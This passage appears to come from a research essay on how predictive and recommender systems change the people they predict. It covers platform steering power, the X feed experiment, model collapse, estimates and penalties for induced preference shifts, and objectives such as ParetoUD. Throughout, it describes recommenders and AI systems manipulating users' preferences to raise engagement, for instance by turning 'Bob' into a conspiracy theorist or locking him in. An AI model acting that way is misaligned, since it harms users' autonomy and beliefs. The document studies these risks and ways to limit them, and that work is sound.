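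If a news recommender steered its users this way, Krueger and colleagues would call it cheating. Retraining towards a stable model doesn't reward steering, because all the candidate models are compared on the same fixed data. An outer loop that selects models for their accuracy on live users does reward it, because it scores each version on data that version helped produce. This selection moves the company towards the optimal model even if nobody there intends to steer users.

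Prediction error is the wrong thing to minimise when a system is meant to steer outcomes, as the collision alarm is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return after discharge so that staff can prevent it, and its predictions turn out wrong when they succeed. The other predicts death, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. The second model therefore looks better when accuracy is the only measure.

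Accuracy among current users can also mislead about potential users. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well findings about an app's existing users carry over to potential users when its predictions affect both. In the worst case, existing users change to fit the predictions while the wider population changes to contradict them. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

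### How much a platform can steer

The scope for steering depends on how far a company can move people at all. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power:

P = the maximum, over the company's possible actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a user's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. P is the largest average change that the company could cause. Under suitable conditions, the company's gain from steering is at most a constant times P, so a company with no power can gain only by learning. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions add to it, and competition between two perfectly interchangeable services removes it.

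Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines to influence what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 queries over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension moved the result down and added advertisements or shopping boxes, its clicks fell by 66%. The effect of ranking was larger on Bing, but the estimates there were less certain.

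An antitrust case motivated the work. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. To estimate Google's power over a rival site from the effect on clicks, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. They reduce the 66% effect by a fifth to allow for the second position. The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, is about 30% of the site's search traffic.

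This kind of experiment gives a lower bound on power, because the company may have more effective actions than the one tested. A small measured effect therefore doesn't prove that the company would gain little by steering. The study also measured where people clicked on a given page, which can change even when what they want stays the same.

### Training on model-generated text

The same loop occurs in language models when text written by earlier models ends up in the training data of later ones. Hardt cites work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, in which repeated training on generated text made models degenerate or lose parts of the original distribution. This is called model collapse. Chance alone can cause such losses. If a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 generated texts will lack it about 37% of the time. A model that exactly fits a sample without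 the phrase will never produce it, and neither will its successors unless real text reintroduces it.

Hardt's analysis leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit at every round. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output doesn't change. If a fixed share of each new training set is real text and the latest model wrote the rest, the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of real text shrinks by that share each round. With 10% real text, the gap halves about every seven rounds.

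The real share can decline over time and the gap will still close completely, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. This holds for shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum stays finite and half of the original gap remains forever.

Developers rarely throw old data away, and keeping it slows the correction. Suppose each round adds a fixed amount of text, 10% of it real, to a pool that retains everything. The gap still closes, but in the long run, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt also cites evidence that keeping real data in the pool helps to prevent collapse, so the slower correction may be worth accepting.

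All these calculations require the real text to be independent of the models. Text from the web may not be, since people publish what chatbots write for them. If the latest model had written half of the 10% counted as real, the true share would be 5%, and in the version without a pool the gap would take about 14 rounds to halve instead of seven.

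## Measuring and limiting changes in users' preferences

To find out whether a feed changes what people think and not just what they click on, researchers have to survey similar people after they have used different feeds.

### Switching a feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this without the platform's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

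Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

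Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and about 20% more conservative posts. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they switched back. In a small subsample at the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

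This could explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes did not detectably change. If the algorithm had already changed whom they followed, removing it would have left much of its influence in place. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) made this argument before the X results appeared. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook altogether became less polarized, which also fits this explanation.

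The explanation is not proven. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey missed, although the asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits. Only 1,206 participants started on that feed, and the effect seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

The study is also only partial evidence of exploited ADS. It shows that a feed changed people's opinions and the accounts they followed, and a recommender can use the list of followed accounts as data. It does not show that X's training selected for this change, or that the change fed back into the model. Engagement rose when the algorithm was switched on, but this may be because the algorithm showed more popular posts, which had nearly five times as many likes on average. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's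 *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. To show that the influence improved the algorithm's performance, an experiment would have to find that the change in opinions made users more engaged or easier to predict.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that video recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, people chose up to five videos in a row from four recommendations at a time. A "slanted" recommender drew three of the four from the same political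 side as the last video, and a "balanced" one drew two from each side. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences that either became more extreme or did not. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did influence moderates, so the survey could detect some effects.

Sessions lasted at most half an hour, so Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. But session length may not fully explain why their result differs from the X result. They cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed people's viewing but again had no detectable effect on attitudes. The X result is therefore good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but only weak evidence that this happens in general.

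All these experiments could also miss changes that affect everyone at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm therefore influences both groups in an experiment to some extent, and comparing them doesn't measure the influence they share. An operator could measure more of the algorithm's effect by assigning whole communities of connected users to the same feed.

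Operators can also run such tests on new algorithms before adopting them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 social media users, combining records of their behaviour with repeated surveys. Its ten preregistered main outcomes included engagement, polarization, mental health and political knowledge. To detect the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found, a test should include people who have not yet used the algorithm, because switching it off for existing users may have no measurable effect.

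### Estimating the shift before deployment

An experiment exposes people to the very influence it is meant to measure. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating the influence from existing logs first. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers uₜ, and an item as a list xₜ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives xₜ · uₜ, the value of the item to the user. The method works as follows:

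1. *Learn a model of users.* Train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's next preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designer has to assume a rule for how they lead to choices. Here, users usually pick items they value highly, with some randomness. The network learns to output preferences that, under this rule, predict the choices in the logs.
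2. *Simulate the new recommender.* Let it recommend items to a modelled user, draw a choice, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat.
3. *Simulate a baseline.* Do the same with a recommender that picks items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts", as an approximation to having no recommender.
4. *Compare the two.* The distance between them is

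D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ*],

where xₜ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, uₜ their preferences under it, and uₜ* their preferences under the baseline. Suppose a user picks a gossip video that is worth 0.9 to them, but would have been worth only 0.3 after the same period with random recommendations. That choice adds 0.6 to D. Because the formula counts only items that users pick, it can miss the loss of an interest that the recommender no longer serves.

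5. *Penalise the difference.* Train the recommender on the value of each pick to the user now, plus its value under the user's initial preferences, plus its value under the baseline preferences. In the experiments all three had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They made users' choices less random in certain regions of the space of possible preferences, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon drove users into one such region, and a myopic recommender did so to a lesser degree. The table gives totals per simulated user, where D is the first column minus the third.

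| Recommender | Value to users at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by baseline preferences | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, users were happy with items that would have had negative value to them under the baseline. The penalty reduced the distance by more than 90%, but it also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that a commercial platform might not accept.

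These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real operator would have to train on the learned model, where the penalty also worked, reducing D from 8.23 to 1.05. The learned model was less reliable for measuring D. It estimated a D of 3.53 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, less than half the true value, but still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. In this test, the estimates were good enough for choosing between recommenders but would have been misleading as a measure of how much a given recommender changes users' preferences.

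Real users would be harder to model. Their preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what the recommender shows them, and the assumed rule linking preferences to choices may be wrong. An operator can partly check the rule by testing it on held-out choices, which worse rules predicted less well. The logs should come from many different recommenders, or the model will have to extrapolate how people respond to recommendations unlike any in the logs.

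The penalty also gives the recommender a reason to keep users' preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues warn that this is different from having no reason to change them. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues are meant to reward neither changing preferences nor preserving them. Carroll and colleagues instead score what users actually choose, so the recommender gains if users keep choosing things that their initial or baseline selves would have liked. They acknowledge that nobody should want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

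### Whose preferences should count

Even a perfect forecast of how a system will change people leaves open which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with small models in which the score for an action depends on the person's current state of mind. In one of them, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob rate these actions differently:

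| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, as a recommender trained on long-term engagement roughly does. Doing nothing earns 10 per step. Showing the content earns −100 on the first step, while Bob still objects to it, and 100 on every later step. Over two steps, the totals are 20 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing him. Over three steps, they are 30 and 100, so the system should influence him.

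Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever. If he stopped believing the theories by chance, the system would convert him back, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because while he is influenced he will ask for more of the same content.

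Serving a person's initial preferences can even mean changing that person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his later self rates each step −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

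| Objective | Which preferences count | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks in an influenced Bob; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet |
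| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Favours clickbait; keeps an influenced Bob influenced |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Somebody has to choose the set; can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | Rules out beneficial influence |
| ParetoUD | All the person's possible preferences, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

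The first six objectives count only some of a person's possible preferences. This fails when the system's influence produced those preferences, or when satisfying them turns the person into someone who objects. The last two objectives avoid the problem by restricting the system. The constrained objective would forbid a tutor from making a pupil more interested in mathematics. ParetoUD would allow it if every version of the pupil agreed, but a single objection blocks any influence, and natural Bob always objects.

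A higher real-time reward doesn't necessarily mean Bob is better off with the content. His own ratings over ten steps add up to 800 with it and 100 without it, but the 800 combines ratings from two different versions of Bob as if they used the same scale. Natural Bob would rate the same ten steps of content at −1,000. Letting natural Bob exaggerate his objection until it outweighed the later gains wouldn't help, because influenced Bob could then exaggerate too.

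Carroll and colleagues describe a personal-training app that can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These ratings are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and not of the conspiracy content. No formula that uses only the ratings can treat the two cases differently, so a designer needs some other information to distinguish them. The examples are invented and do not establish how often each objective would fail in practice.

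### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD as so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They propose allowing influence within limits. If pₜ stands for a person's preferences at step t, the system's influence at that step is

Δ(t) = the distance between the expected pₜ with the system and the expected pₜ under a baseline.

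The system may do whatever else it is designed to do, provided that

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total budget and δ a limit for each step. Kanwal and Tran intend the first condition to limit the size of the change and the second its speed. The formulas do something slightly different. Δ(t) is the whole gap from the baseline at step t, including whatever built up earlier, so a system could push someone all the way to δ in a single step and still comply. A limit on speed would have to apply to the change in Δ from one step to the next. The budget, for its part, charges for a lasting change again at every step. A gap of 0.1 that never closes uses up a budget of 2 after 20 steps, even if the system caused it on the first day and has done nothing since. This would count heavily against a good teacher.

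Comparing expected preferences can also hide large effects. If a system is equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes, their expected preferences may not change at all. Averaging over users would cause a similar problem with the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, because it singled out the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

Whether an algorithm stays within a limit depends on the baseline it is compared with. For X, the obvious baseline is the chronological feed, but the measured gap would be about 0.12 standard deviations for people new to the algorithm and close to zero for those already using it. The same algorithm could therefore break a limit or satisfy it, depending on whom the operator tested. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies with the purpose, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also note that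 a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. They have not tested the proposal, and they do not specify the distance measure or either limit.

Limiting the amount of influence does not restrict its direction, so a system rewarded for engagement would still have an incentive to use its permitted influence to raise engagement. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including that people should endorse the outcome in retrospect. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, similarly argues that recommenders should serve the desires people endorse on reflection, which often can't be inferred from their clicks, and favours systems that users can control. But if people judge only at the end, requiring their endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once influenced, would endorse his own conversion.

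Another condition, more helpful in Bob's case, forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would rule out false conspiracy stories but still allow Diana's app to nudge her. It would not settle whether the shift on X was acceptable, since moving immigration up a list of political priorities is not a factual error.
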